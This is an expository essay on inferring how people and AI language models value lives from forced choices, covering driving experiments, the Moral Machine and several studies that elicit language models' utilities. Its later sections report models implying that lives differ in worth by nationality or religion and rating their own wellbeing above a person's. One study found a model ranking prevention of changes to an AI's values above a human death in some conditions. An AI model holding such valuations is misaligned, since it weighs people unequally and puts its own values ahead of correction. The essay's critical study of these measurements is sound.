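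A few exceptions make the best-fitting gap finite, but they also determine its size. If one driver in 100 hits the person rather than the goat, the gap is ln(99/1) = 4.60. If two do, it is 3.89. When some of the exceptions are wrong key presses, as in the driving experiment, the apparent value of a person relative to a goat depends partly on those mistakes.

We learn from choices between one person and one goat that people rank the person higher, but not by how much. A driver will spare the person whether a person counts as much as ten goats or a million. *Rescaling quality of life values from discrete choice experiments* describes the same limit in measuring quality of life. If all respondents agreed that every state of at least middling quality was better than death, researchers could not estimate how much the higher levels of quality added.

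### Exchange rates need numbers

A study can show how many goats count as much as a person only if it varies the number of goats. The Swedish road-safety survey varied the number of people of different ages. Its model multiplies each weight by a number of people, so saving nobody has a value of zero. Adding 10 to every weight would therefore make the predictions wrong. For one child against four elderly drivers, the weighted sum would go from 0.052 to about −30. So the Swedish weights support the claim that a ten-year-old pedestrian counts as much as 4.81 drivers aged 70, but the driving experiment's coefficients don't support a claim of this kind about the boy and the man.

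*Preferences for aspects of antenatal and newborn screening*, a review of health surveys, suggests comparing ratios of fitted weights because the noise level cancels out, but warns that a ratio needs its own confidence interval. Two fairly precise weights can still have a very imprecise ratio.

The Swedish model assumes that lives add up, so that saving ten people is ten times as good as saving one. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, use a different assumption to study large language models, the programs behind chatbots. They ask a language model which of two outcomes it prefers, with many of the outcomes consisting of some number of units of a good, such as lives in a particular country. From the answers they estimate a utility for each outcome, meaning a number that is higher the more the language model favours it. They then fit a curve for each good:

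U(N) = a ln N + b.

Here N is the number of units. Since ln 1 = 0, b is the utility of a single unit. Utility rises by the slope, a, each time N grows by a factor of e (about 2.72).

Suppose that two kinds of life have the same slope a but different constants, b₁ and b₂. The exchange rate comes from finding the numbers N₁ and N₂ at which their utilities are equal:

a ln N₁ + b₁ = a ln N₂ + b₂

ln(N₂/N₁) = (b₁ − b₂)/a

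N₂/N₁ = e^((b₁ − b₂)/a).

If one life of the first kind has a utility 1 higher than one of the second, the exchange rate is e² ≈ 7.4 when a is 0.5 and e³ ≈ 20.1 when a is 1/3. Adding a constant to every utility or multiplying them all by the same factor doesn't change the rate, so the missing zero and the unknown amount of noise don't affect it.

The exchange rate is very sensitive to the slope, however. A chooser who pays little attention to numbers has a small slope, which makes the exchange rate enormous. With a = 0.1, the same gap of 1 implies that one life counts as much as 22,000 others, though the chooser may only have a mild preference for one group and a habit of ignoring how many people are in each. A small slope also magnifies errors in the gap. If the gap is 1 with a margin of 0.2 either way, then at a = 1/3 the exchange rate lies anywhere from 11 to 37, before allowing for error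 in the slope.

With a simple sum, U(N) = vN, each life of a given kind adds the same amount v, and the exchange rate is v₁/v₂ however many lives are at stake. With the logarithmic curve, each further life adds less. At a = 0.5, saving a second person adds 0.35 to the utility and saving the hundredth adds 0.005. Going from one survivor to ten adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000. Mazeika and colleagues report that the curve often fits the language models' choices very well, though they leave cases where it fits badly out of their plots. The curve is therefore a reasonable description of those choices, but it would be hard to defend as a moral principle, because the hundredth person has as much to lose as the second.

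Mazeika and colleagues also fit a separate slope for each good. When the slopes differ, solving the same equation gives

N₂/N₁ = e^((b₁ − b₂)/a₂) · N₁^(a₁/a₂ − 1),

and the exchange rate depends on how many lives one starts with. The table shows the rate for a utility gap of 1 between single lives:

| Lives of the first kind (N₁) | Rate if a₁ = 1/2 and a₂ = 1/3 | Rate if a₁ = 1/3 and a₂ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
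| 1 | 20.1 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 63.5 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 201 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 635 | 0.74 |

In the right-hand column, the ranking reverses as the number of lives grows. One life of the first kind counts for more than seven of the second, but 1,000 of the first count for less than 1,000 of the second.

The exchange rate also depends on which kind of life we start from. With the slopes in the middle column, one life of the first kind equals 20.1 of the second, but one life of the second kind equals 0.135 of the first, which implies a rate of 7.4. Mazeika and colleagues combine comparisons in both directions into a single rate for each pair. Unless the slopes are equal, that rate is a kind of average and may not hold for any particular number of lives.

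### Cycles and ties

All these calculations assume that a single number can represent each option. This requires preferences to be transitive, so that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The usual test is to take three options, ask about all three pairs and count how often the answers form a cycle, as with the goat, the boar and the deer. Mazeika and colleagues did this with random triples from 500 outcomes and found cycles less than 1% of the time for the largest language models.

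This is good evidence of a stable order, but most of the comparisons were probably easy. The outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and cycles are unlikely among options so far apart. Close options determine the exchange rates, and cycles among them are harder to interpret. Suppose A, B and C lie on a single scale, spaced 0.64 apart. If we record one answer per pair, chance alone will produce a cycle about 19% of the time.

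A stricter test is whether the differences between coefficients add up. If people choose A over B 65.5% of the time and B over C equally often, a logistic model predicts that they will choose A over C about 78% of the time. If they did so only 60% of the time, their preferences could still be transitive and the order of the coefficients correct, but the differences between the coefficients would be wrong, so the values would not form an interval scale.

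Pooling can also create cycles when every individual is consistent. If there are three equal groups of drivers, the first might rank the animals goat, boar, deer, the second boar, deer, goat, and the third deer, goat, boar. Two thirds of drivers would then prefer the goat to the boar, two thirds the boar to the deer, and two thirds the deer to the goat. Hardly any driver in the 2017 experiment can have judged all three pairs in the slow condition, so we can't infer from the cycle there whether any driver was inconsistent.

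Forced choices also make ties hard to detect. If six participants consider two people exactly equal and each choose at random, they will split three to three only 31% of the time, and otherwise the group will appear to have a preference. With enough trials the split approaches 50%, and the model gives both people the same value. But it would also do so if participants could not decide, if they thought it wrong to choose between people at all, or if half firmly preferred one person and half the other. An experiment can begin to separate these cases only if it lets people decline to choose or ask for equal treatment, as some later ones have.

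Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to choose between $3,000 and a car, and it picked whichever came first. It always took the money when the sum was $10,000, and always took the car when the sum was $1,000. The researchers concluded that picking the first option indicates indifference. They therefore averaged over both orders, which records a 50–50 preference in such cases, and found that this made their fitted utilities better at predicting other choices.

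The averaging seems a sensible way to remove the effect of order, but it doesn't establish that GPT-4o values the car at $3,000. If the two were equal, $3,001 should be enough to tip the choice, and the example shows only that more than tripling the sum does so. If $4,000 also tied with the car, the two ties couldn't both mean equality, because $4,000 is worth more than $3,000. They would more plausibly mark a range in which GPT-4o has no settled ranking. Raising the sum in small steps would show whether there is such a range. The same test works for lives. If adding one person to either side does not break a tie, the chooser did not regard the two sides as equal.

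### Checking a claimed exchange rate

Anyone who reads that one life is worth so many of another can ask the following questions:

- Did the choices vary how many lives were on each side? If it was always one against one, they give an order at most.
- Is the rate a ratio of two coefficients that don't multiply a number of lives? If so, it depends on an arbitrary zero.
- How many choices went against the majority, and could they have been slips?
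- Does the model add lives up or use a curve, and for what number of lives does the rate hold?
- Did the choosers respond to numbers much at all? If they hardly did, an extreme rate may only reflect that.
- How wide is the margin of error around the rate itself?
- Could the choosers call the options equal or decline to choose, and if not, what did the researchers do with apparent ties?

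## Humans against animals in larger experiments

The 2017 driving experiment had too few trials to show whether people weigh humans and animals on one scale or simply put humans first. Larger experiments can distinguish these possibilities a little better because they also vary the number of victims, who is breaking the law and who is in the car's path.

Psychologists were studying how people weigh human lives against animal lives in the 1990s. In *An empirical study of moral intuitions*, Petrinovich, O'Neill and Jorgensen (1993) gave university students a questionnaire with two moral dilemmas and estimated which features of the victims affected the answers most. Species had one of the strongest effects, along with kinship and whether a victim was a Nazi. The number of individuals mattered less, and the difference between acting and not acting had only a weak effect. In *A preliminary cross-cultural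 study of moral intuitions*, O'Neill (1998) reports that Taiwanese students answered much as American students had.

According to *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, an online article, people give humans a higher moral status than animals even when the animals' mental capacities are equal or greater. If so, we could not predict people's choices from estimates of animal welfare, such as Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges, however accurate those estimates became.

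People's answers also depend on how the question is worded. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, described the same outcomes to some participants as killing and to others as saving, and the wording strongly influenced their choices. In a model fitted to only one wording, part of that influence would appear to come from the victims themselves.

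### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) used a public website that opened in June 2016. Visitors saw drawings of a self-driving car whose brakes had failed, which could either stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. They clicked on the outcome they preferred and could not rate the two as equal. The site collected almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

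Each group had between one and five characters, drawn from a set of twenty that included a man, a girl, a baby in a stroller, a criminal, a dog and a cat. A session had thirteen dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the other twelve were divided equally among six themes: species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status. The software also varied which group was in the car's path, whether one group was inside the car, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

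The species dilemmas always set equal numbers of pets and humans against each other, for example three dogs against three people, so they cannot show how many dogs would outweigh a person. The number dilemmas started with two identical groups and added characters to one of them, so visitors did not have to give up one kind of life for more of another. They might, for example, choose between a man and a man with a girl. Only the random dilemmas could set one person against several dogs, and they would seldom have done so.

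The researchers measured each preference by its average marginal component effect. This is the change in the probability that visitors spare a group when one attribute of the group changes, averaged over everything else that varies. Suppose that visitors spare the humans in 90% of species dilemmas when the humans cross legally and in 70% when they cross illegally. If both situations are equally common, visitors spare the humans 80% of the time and the pets 20% of the time. The effect of being human is then

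0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60.

The published effect of being young rather than old is 0.49. Because a younger group always faced an older one, visitors must have spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time. Number had a larger effect than age, and species had the largest effect of all. The preference for staying on course over swerving was only 0.06, so visitors let the car continue straight about 53% of the time.

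Visitors chose to take part, and most of those who filled in a survey were college-educated men in their twenties or thirties. When Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match the national population, the order of the largest effects did not change. Reweighting can't correct for other differences between people who visit such a site and people who don't. Bigman and Gray (2020) argue in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that forcing people to choose makes them appear to want human lives treated unequally. Their argument concerns distinctions such as rich and poor, and does not obviously extend to pets.

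### Why an effect on probability is not a value of life

An average marginal component effect depends on which dilemmas the researchers include. In the example above, if humans crossed illegally three times as often as legally, visitors would spare them 75% of the time and the effect would fall to 0.50, even though no one's preferences had changed. Awad and colleagues make a similar point about adding dilemmas between groups of the same type. If half of the age dilemmas were between two young groups or two old groups, the effect of age would be about half as large.

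The effect also has a maximum of 1, however strong the preference is. Anyone who always spares the humans when the numbers are equal reaches it, whether they would sacrifice one person to save two dogs or only to save a thousand. We therefore cannot use the sizes of effects to compare differences in value. The species effect is somewhat larger than the age effect, but this does not mean that the difference in value between a person and a dog is only somewhat larger than that between a child and a pensioner.

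The effects for single characters are even easier to misread. From the random dilemmas, Awad and colleagues estimated how replacing a lone man or woman with another character changed the probability that visitors would spare the character. The probability rose by 0.15 for a girl and fell by 0.16 for a cat. If these effects measured value, a cat would be about as far below an adult as a girl is above one.

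The effects are similar because the lone character usually faced a group, and visitors tended to save the larger number. If they spared a lone adult in 30% of these dilemmas, for example, replacing the adult with another character could lower that figure by at most 30 percentage points. The order of the characters is more informative than the differences in size between their effects. Visitors were least likely to spare a lone cat, followed by a criminal, a dog and an old woman. The criminal ranked below the dog even though the preference for humans over pets was the strongest in the experiment.

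Awad and colleagues also compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters, which they call Western, Eastern and Southern. The Southern cluster, which includes Latin America, France and several territories with French influence, had a much weaker preference for humans over pets than the other two. More religious respondents were more inclined to spare humans.

These comparisons are relative, so a country with a low score can still have a strong preference. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, 2026) explains this for scores scaled so that the country with the weakest preference gets 0 and the country with the strongest gets 1. On the preference for saving more lives, Japan scores 0.00 and the United States 0.68, but respondents in both countries favour the larger group. If the underlying effects ranged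 from 0.40 to 0.60, respondents in a country scoring 0 would still save the larger group 70% of the time.

### A value for each feature, and for each respondent

Researchers have to fit a model to infer values from these choices. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) gives weights to features such as young, female or non-human instead of to whole characters. A character's value is the sum of its features' weights, and a group's value is the sum of its members' values. The same logistic curve as before converts the difference between the two groups' values into a probability of swerving. If a respondent's weights are 0.6 for young, 0.3 for female and −1.2 for non-human, a girl has a value of 0.9 and a dog −1.2. The difference is 2.1, so the model predicts that the respondent will save the girl 89% of the time.

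The model also gives each respondent separate weights, which the 2017 driving experiment did not. It assumes that the weights of people in one group, such as a country, scatter around a shared average:

wᵢ ~ Normal(w_g, Σ_g).

Here wᵢ is the list of weights for person i, w_g is the group's average, and Σ_g describes how much people differ and which weights tend to go together. For example, a high weight on babies can suggest a high weight on pregnant women. The model can therefore estimate a person's weights from a few answers by combining them with data from the rest of the group.

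Kim and colleagues tested the model by fitting it to eight judgments from each respondent and predicting the next five. It did better than both a version with only shared weights and one that treated each respondent in isolation. The individual values for animals must still be rough, because only two of the thirteen dilemmas were species dilemmas, and eight judgments would include just one or two of them on average. Most of what the model infers about how someone values a dog therefore comes from other people's judgments.

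They also looked at response times in 22,451 judgments by 1,727 Americans. People took longer when the model's predicted probability of swerving was close to 50%. We would expect this if a small gap in value makes a choice hard, so it suggests that the fitted gaps partly reflect how strongly people prefer one side. It does not show that the preferences are right. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) point out in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* that such fitted utilities only measure what people prefer.

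### What plain values left out

A model can beat its rivals and still miss something that all of them leave out. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, looked for such gaps by comparing simple models with a neural network, a flexible program that can learn almost any pattern given enough data. They used about 12.5 million Moral Machine decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. They fitted each model to 80% of the decisions and tested it on the rest:

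| Model | What it uses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | One value for every character | 57.1% |
| Animals vs. people | One value for humans and one for animals | 63.0% |
| Utilitarian | A separate value for each of the 20 characters | 73.2% |
| Expanded | The same, plus penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally | 76.3% |
| Expanded, with dilemma types | The same, plus six terms for the type of dilemma | 77.1% |
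| Neural network | Any pattern in the same information | 77.4% |

On the Moral Machine data, going from two values to twenty raised accuracy by ten points. In the 2017 driving experiment, however, using a separate value for each obstacle barely improved on using one for each of five categories. One reason for the difference is that most Moral Machine dilemmas set humans against humans, and a model with a single value for all humans cannot predict those choices.

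The amount of data also affects which model performs best. The simple models did very well with as many decisions as a large laboratory experiment might collect, and the neural network outperformed them only with more than 100,000 decisions. The driving experiment had far fewer, with 909 trials in each time condition.

Even the neural network was wrong more than a fifth of the time. These errors don't count against using values, because respondents disagreed with one another and the network had no information about who was answering. It is fairer to judge the simple models against the network. A model with twenty values achieved most of the network's accuracy, and adding a few terms made up nearly all of the difference.

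The researchers found those terms by looking at dilemmas where the network was right and the expanded model wrong. Several of them set a person who was crossing illegally against a cat that was crossing legally, with the car heading for the person:

| Person in the car's path | Respondents who spared the person | Expanded model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby in a stroller | 82.6% | 42.5% | 80.1% |
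| Pregnant woman | 77.9% | 41.1% | 79.7% |
| Man | 69.2% | 30.8% | 73.4% |
| Old woman | 67.0% | 30.6% | 62.2% |

The expanded model wrongly predicted that most respondents would save the cat. It had learned large penalties for swerving to save someone and for saving someone who was breaking the law. Both counted against the person, and together they outweighed the difference in value between a person and a cat. Agrawal and colleagues therefore added a term that favours the humans whenever a dilemma sets humans against animals.

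The figures in the table are also evidence against a rule that always puts humans first. If everyone followed such a rule, the person's age would make no difference against a cat, but respondents spared the baby more often than the old woman. The expanded model puts the four people in the same order as the respondents do, but it underestimates the preference for the human by a similar amount each time. For the pregnant woman, the log-odds are 1.26 in the data and −0.36 in the model, a difference of 1.62, and for the other three the difference is between 1.5 and 1.9. The model's values seem to rank people well but leave out a roughly constant advantage that humans have over animals. That advantage is probably smaller in general, because the researchers picked these cases for the model's poor performance on them.

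Lowering the value of every animal would not have the same effect as the added term. It would widen the gap five times as much for five people against five cats as for one person against one cat, while the added term is the same in both cases. It would also make the model less likely to save a man with a dog over an identical man alone. Because the added term applies only to direct choices between humans and animals, the model can give a little weight to an animal accompanying a human and still strongly favor humans over animals.

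The design of the Moral Machine may have encouraged the rule, which could explain some of the added advantage for humans. The six types of dilemma that the researchers added match the six themes that the website used to generate its dilemmas. Visitors did not know the themes, but a choice between four people and four pets makes the theme fairly obvious. Drivers on a real road would rarely face such a clear contrast.

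The term for humans against animals also had exceptions. When all the humans were criminals, respondents sometimes preferred the animals or favoured the humans only slightly. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) call this effect criminal dehumanization in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*. They confirmed it in a separate experiment, along with two effects related to responsibility.

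In that paper, the researchers compared the simple models with the network instead of directly with the raw answers because the largest disagreements between a model and a huge data set often come from flaws in the data. In one dilemma, the car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats on the other side. More than 99% of the 649 recorded answers were to let the four people die, while the simple model and the network both predicted the opposite. The researchers attribute cases like this to noise, but ordinary sampling error can't explain such a lopsided result from 649 independent people. Under the website's rules, a dilemma with these eight characters should also have come up only a handful of times. Repeated submissions from one source seem a more likely cause. In any case, the researchers were right not to invent a moral principle to explain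 the result.

### More people, and one's own life

Participants in the Moral Machine said what a car should do. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) instead had 189 people drive a virtual car and make the choices themselves. All the potential victims were human, but the experiment varied their number more systematically than most studies with animals do.

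Only seven of the 189 participants hit the larger group when the choice was between one adult and two, twelve when it was one against four, and seven when it was one against six. Drivers also spared younger people over older ones. The researchers added kneeling adults to check that drivers were not just reacting to a child's small size, and drivers still favoured the children.

A logistic model that adds up lives fits the results for group size badly. If seven drivers in 189 hit two people instead of one, the log-odds of saving the larger group are ln(182/7) = 3.26, which would be the value of one extra life. The log-odds for six people against one would then be 5 × 3.26 = 16.3, and practically nobody would hit the six, but seven drivers did. The simplest explanation is that a few drivers in every condition slipped or ignored the instructions, while everyone else saved the larger group whatever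 its size. The data therefore support a preference for saving more people, but we can't use them to estimate how much each additional person counts.

In one condition, drivers could save a group on the road only by driving onto the sidewalk and hitting one person there. The best-fitting switch point, the group size at which drivers start to save the group, lay between two and three people. In another condition, drivers could save the group only by driving off a cliff, and the switch point lay between four and five. About half of the participants in the cliff condition were willing to sacrifice themselves even for the fewest people. Some participants said afterwards that the car had seemed too slow to kill anyone, so they may have thought they were choosing between certain death for themselves and injuries for others.

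Researchers can keep one person on one side of a dilemma and add dogs to the other until participants switch to saving the dogs. The number of dogs at which they switch, or switch point, is closer to an exchange rate than any result from the species dilemmas. If some participants never switch, however many dogs are added, that would be evidence that they give humans strict priority. The average switch point would then not be very informative, because it would combine people who weigh dogs against humans with people who refuse to.

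### One rule for dogs and another for people

People may apply different rules to humans and animals, as well as valuing them differently. Suppose that most people would push one dog off a footbridge to save five dogs, but would not push one person off to save five people. This would be a problem for any model that considers only a single value for each victim. If a dog has value d and a person has value p, pushing gains 4d in the first case and 4p in the second. Both gains are positive, so the model recommends pushing in both cases.

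Subtracting a fixed penalty c for the act of pushing would not make the model recommend pushing a dog but not a person. With the penalty, the model recommends pushing only if 4v > c, where v is the value of each victim. People value a human (p) more than a dog (d), so whenever 4d > c, 4p > c too. Making the penalty a multiple of the victim's value, k × v, doesn't help either, because the condition becomes 4v > kv, or k < 4, for both dogs and people.

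To fit both choices, the penalty must be less than 4d for a dog and more than 4p for a person. For example, if a dog has a value of 1 and a person a value of 100, the penalty might be 2 for a dog and 500 for a person. The penalty for using a person is then 250 times that for using a dog, although a person's value is only 100 times a dog's. We would need at least two numbers for each kind of victim, one for how bad the death is and one for how wrong it is to cause it in that way.

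The best reply is that steering a car differs from pushing someone off a bridge, because whoever the car hits is in its way and is not used to stop it. If the penalty for steering towards a victim is small, or the same for every victim, single values may be enough to predict choices on the road. The Moral Machine results give this reply some support, since participants' overall preference for staying on course was only 0.06.

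Even for steering, though, the weight of the act seems to vary around that average, depending on who the victims are. Agrawal and colleagues found that respondents weighted swerving differently when choosing between men and women, or between fit and less fit people, than when choosing between young and old. Their model's mistakes about cats also suggest that penalties learned mostly from choices between humans are too large for choices between a human and an animal.

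A single-value model would fit the choices better if it gave each victim a separate value in each situation, such as one for a man whom the car can save only by swerving. But engineers could then no longer measure the man's value once and use it wherever he appears, which was much of the model's appeal. A small set of values with a few added terms is more useful, and it predicted the Moral Machine decisions almost as well as the neural network did. However, its values are reliable only when used with those terms and for dilemmas like the ones that produced them.

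## The values implied by language models' choices

Researchers can fit values to a language model's choices the same way they fit them to a person's. They can ask the model hundreds of thousands of questions, far more than a person could answer without tiring. They can also change one line of the instructions and repeat all the questions, to test whether the fitted values come from the model or from the way the questions are asked.

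Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 language models, none newer than 2024, on their 500 outcomes. In each question, they described two outcomes as observations about the state of the world and asked which implied state the model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". Because the answers vary, they usually asked each question ten times. The outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so the researchers' software concentrated on pairs that it had rarely compared and whose estimated utilities were close.

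Their model treats the utility of each outcome as partly random. An outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)).

As in the Swedish road-safety survey, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 1, the probability is Φ(0.71), or 76%. If both spreads are 0.5, it rises to 92%. Each outcome here has its own amount of noise, whereas the logistic models of the driving experiment assumed the same amount everywhere.

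The researchers estimated exchange rates by varying the number of lives in each outcome and fitting their logarithmic curve. They found that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist's. It also valued Pakistani lives above Chinese ones, and Chinese lives above American ones. When the outcomes were years of healthy life, GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers note that the same model may deny such preferences when asked about them directly. The method can also compare animal species, and the researchers mention the goat as a possible unit.

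Even a mild preference can produce an exchange rate of ten American lives to one Japanese life. If the slope of the curve is 0.3 and both spreads are 1, a language model with this rate would choose one Japanese life over one American life only 69% of the time.

### Rewording, ties and reasoning

To check whether the utilities depended on the wording, Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, changed the punctuation, rephrased the request, relabelled the options and placed the questions after long logs of software work. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly, but this doesn't show that the exchange rates are stable. The outcomes vary so much in value that the correlation stays high even if outcomes of similar value, such as lives in different countries, swap ranks.

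The question is also ambiguous. It is about which state of the world is preferable given an observation, which is not quite the same as whom to save. Suppose we learn that doctors in Switzerland have cured a hundred people of cholera. This is good news, but it also implies a cholera outbreak in Switzerland. The same report from a country where cholera is common would be less of a bad sign. Someone could therefore prefer the second report while valuing Swiss lives as much as any others.

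The researchers reply that their questions concern terminal illness, which exists everywhere, so a rescue implies little else about a country. When they added that the people would otherwise die, the results changed little. This answers the cholera example fairly well. But one critic reran part of the experiment and also stated in each option that the other group would die. With this wording, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini distinguished much less between religions and between nationalities, though their exchange rates were still not exactly one. Under the researchers' interpretation, the two wordings should describe the same choice.

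The researchers have said that letting a language model reason before it answers also brings the exchange rates much closer to one. They compare its values without and with reasoning to people's quick and slow judgements. On this view both sets of values are real, but a statement that GPT-4o values one life at ten others is incomplete unless it specifies that GPT-4o had to answer without reasoning first.

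A language model might also value all lives equally but be given no option to answer that way. GPT-4o tends to break ties by answering "A", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, by answering "B". Averaging over both orders, as Mazeika and colleagues do, removes this effect, but it doesn't help if the language model breaks ties by the content of the options. Suppose that, with a neutral option, a language model would call two nationalities equal 80% of the time, prefer one 15% of the time and prefer the other 5% of the time. If it must choose and always breaks ties in favour of the one it prefers more often, it will choose that nationality 95% of the time in either order. The fitted model would then show a large difference in value, even though the language model would usually call the two equal if it could. To detect this, researchers would have to offer the neutral answer.

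### The same choice in an essay and on Reddit

A language model usually answers such questions while writing something for someone. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, therefore tested whether the writing task affects the values implied by a model's choices. They gave five language models the same pairwise questions, either with no writing task or with a request to write a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The models could reason briefly before choosing, and they made more than 1.2 million decisions in total.

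One experiment had five language models compare 15 countries on traits such as beauty, culture and democracy. Results differed significantly in 37% of the comparisons between two writing tasks. To check this against ordinary noise, the researchers also paraphrased the question and changed the randomness of the answers for one of the models, Llama 3.3 70B. Changing the writing task made a significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons for that model, compared with 3 of 30 for paraphrasing and 8 of 150 for randomness. About a fifth of all decisions about countries depended on which option came first, so near-ties were common.

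The other experiment covered 50 outcomes, including deaths averted in seven world regions, sums of money, animals saved and changes to AI systems. Here the broad order was stable across writing tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings from any two tasks (1 means an identical order). The order within categories was less stable, and 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. Outcomes about animals shifted the most, by about three places on average, and world events such as nuclear war shifted the least.

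Small changes in rank can matter. For six of the seven regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three conditions.

Trhlik and colleagues also calculated exchange rates by setting the utility of "no change" at zero in every condition and dividing the utility of one outcome by that of another. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest of the five rates was 2.47 times the smallest. This ratio ranged from 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the five language models, to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

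These rates differ from those that Mazeika and colleagues report. Every outcome about death involved a single death, so the rates can't show how many deaths in one region would equal one in another. Dividing utilities also gives unstable results when the second outcome is close to "no change". If its utility goes from 0.1 to 0.2, the rate halves, although the utility has hardly moved. This probably explains some of the largest shifts, which exceeded a factor of 20 in the most extreme tenth of pairs. Comparing a life with a large sum of money avoids much of this problem, but the value of a life still varied by a factor of about 1.9.

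The exchange rate between lives could be even less stable, because with the logarithmic curve, doubling the gap in utility between two nationalities squares the rate. A rate of ten to one would become a hundred to one.

A language model may take different positions in a Reddit post and an essay without any change in its preferences, just as a ghostwriter can without changing her values. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a change in preferences from a change in what the model infers the user wants. The same problem applies just as much to the question without a writing task. A bare request for "A" or "B" also suggests something about what the user wants, so there is no obvious reason to consider that answer the sincere one.

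### What the fitted values predict

If the fitted utilities reflect something like a goal, they should predict other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first repeated the measurement with seven newer language models. The outcomes were political policies and lives saved, with the lives grouped by religion, nationality or animal species. The utilities predicted choices left out of the fitting with a mean accuracy of 94.4% overall and 93.7% for animals, so one scale summarizes the answers to this type of question very well.

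The researchers then asked the same language models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate texts from Chinese. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its text won a competition. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other language models judged the pairs of texts without knowing which outcome each text was written for.

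| What the researchers compared | How often the first text won |
|---|---|
| A highly ranked outcome against a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make an effort against none | 76.8% |
| "You are world-class" against "You are skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The result for preferred outcomes is indistinguishable from chance, and a wider gap in utility did not increase it. The other rows show that the language models could write better or worse and that the judges detected the difference. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the elicited preferences don't act as incentives.

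This is good evidence against the idea that GPT-4o's successors work harder for the lives they rank highly. It is weaker evidence about how they would choose between lives, because the experiment tested effort, whereas a machine in an accident has to select an outcome. A translator may care which charity receives a donation and still translate equally well for both. Zhou and Ackerman mention an earlier experiment by Slama and colleagues that is closer to such a choice. In that experiment, the language models' preferences matched their advice on donations and what they refused to do. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, and the largest language models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. So the utilities partly predict what language models recommend, at least when the question resembles the ones used to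 measure the utilities.

### Tractors and animals

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tests how language models weigh animals against fuel in a simulated world. Nine models each control two tractors that carry corn across a pasture to a barn. The pasture contains rocks, hay bales, nine farm animals and nine wild ones. An autopilot drives the tractors but stops at each obstacle, where the model chooses whether to drive over it, swerve around it or leave the pasture.

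Driving over a rock uses 10 units of fuel and damages the tractor, while driving over an animal or a hay bale does neither. Swerving uses 2 units in 73% of cases, none in 22%, and 4 or more in the rest. A fresh copy of the language model makes each decision, with no memory of the previous ones.

The instructions say that the team's score will depend on the corn it delivers, its teamwork and its morality, which they deliberately leave undefined. In a second version the researchers removed the references to morality. Neither version says anything about how to treat animals. Each language model played 30 games with each version:

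| Language model | Animals driven over, with morality in the score | Animals driven over, without it | Hay bales driven over, with morality in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100.0% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100.0% | 92% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% | 95% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.8% | (not comparable) | 100% |
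| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100.0% | 100% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 88.8% | 92.2% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% | 99% |

The last two don't reason before they answer. Claude Sonnet 5 normally does, but its reasoning was effectively off in the games without the morality criterion, and it ran over 99% of the animals in them. All nine models avoided at least 99% of the rocks, so they understood the controls and the consequences of a collision. Sparing animals did not prevent a good harvest. GPT-5.6 Terra spared nearly all of them and brought in more of its crew's own corn than any other language model.

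The values implied by the table differ greatly depending on whether the score included morality. Most of the language models valued an animal at more than 2 units of fuel and a hay bale at less when it did, but valued both at less than 2 units when it didn't. Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that a pig "is a living creature" when the score included morality, and that it was "just an obstacle that gets flattened for free" when the score didn't.

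The effect of the morality criterion depends on reasoning. With the criterion, turning reasoning off raised the share of animals driven over from 4.5% to 94.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 5.4% to 60.9% for GPT-5 mini. Without the criterion, reasoning changed the share by at most 8 percentage points.

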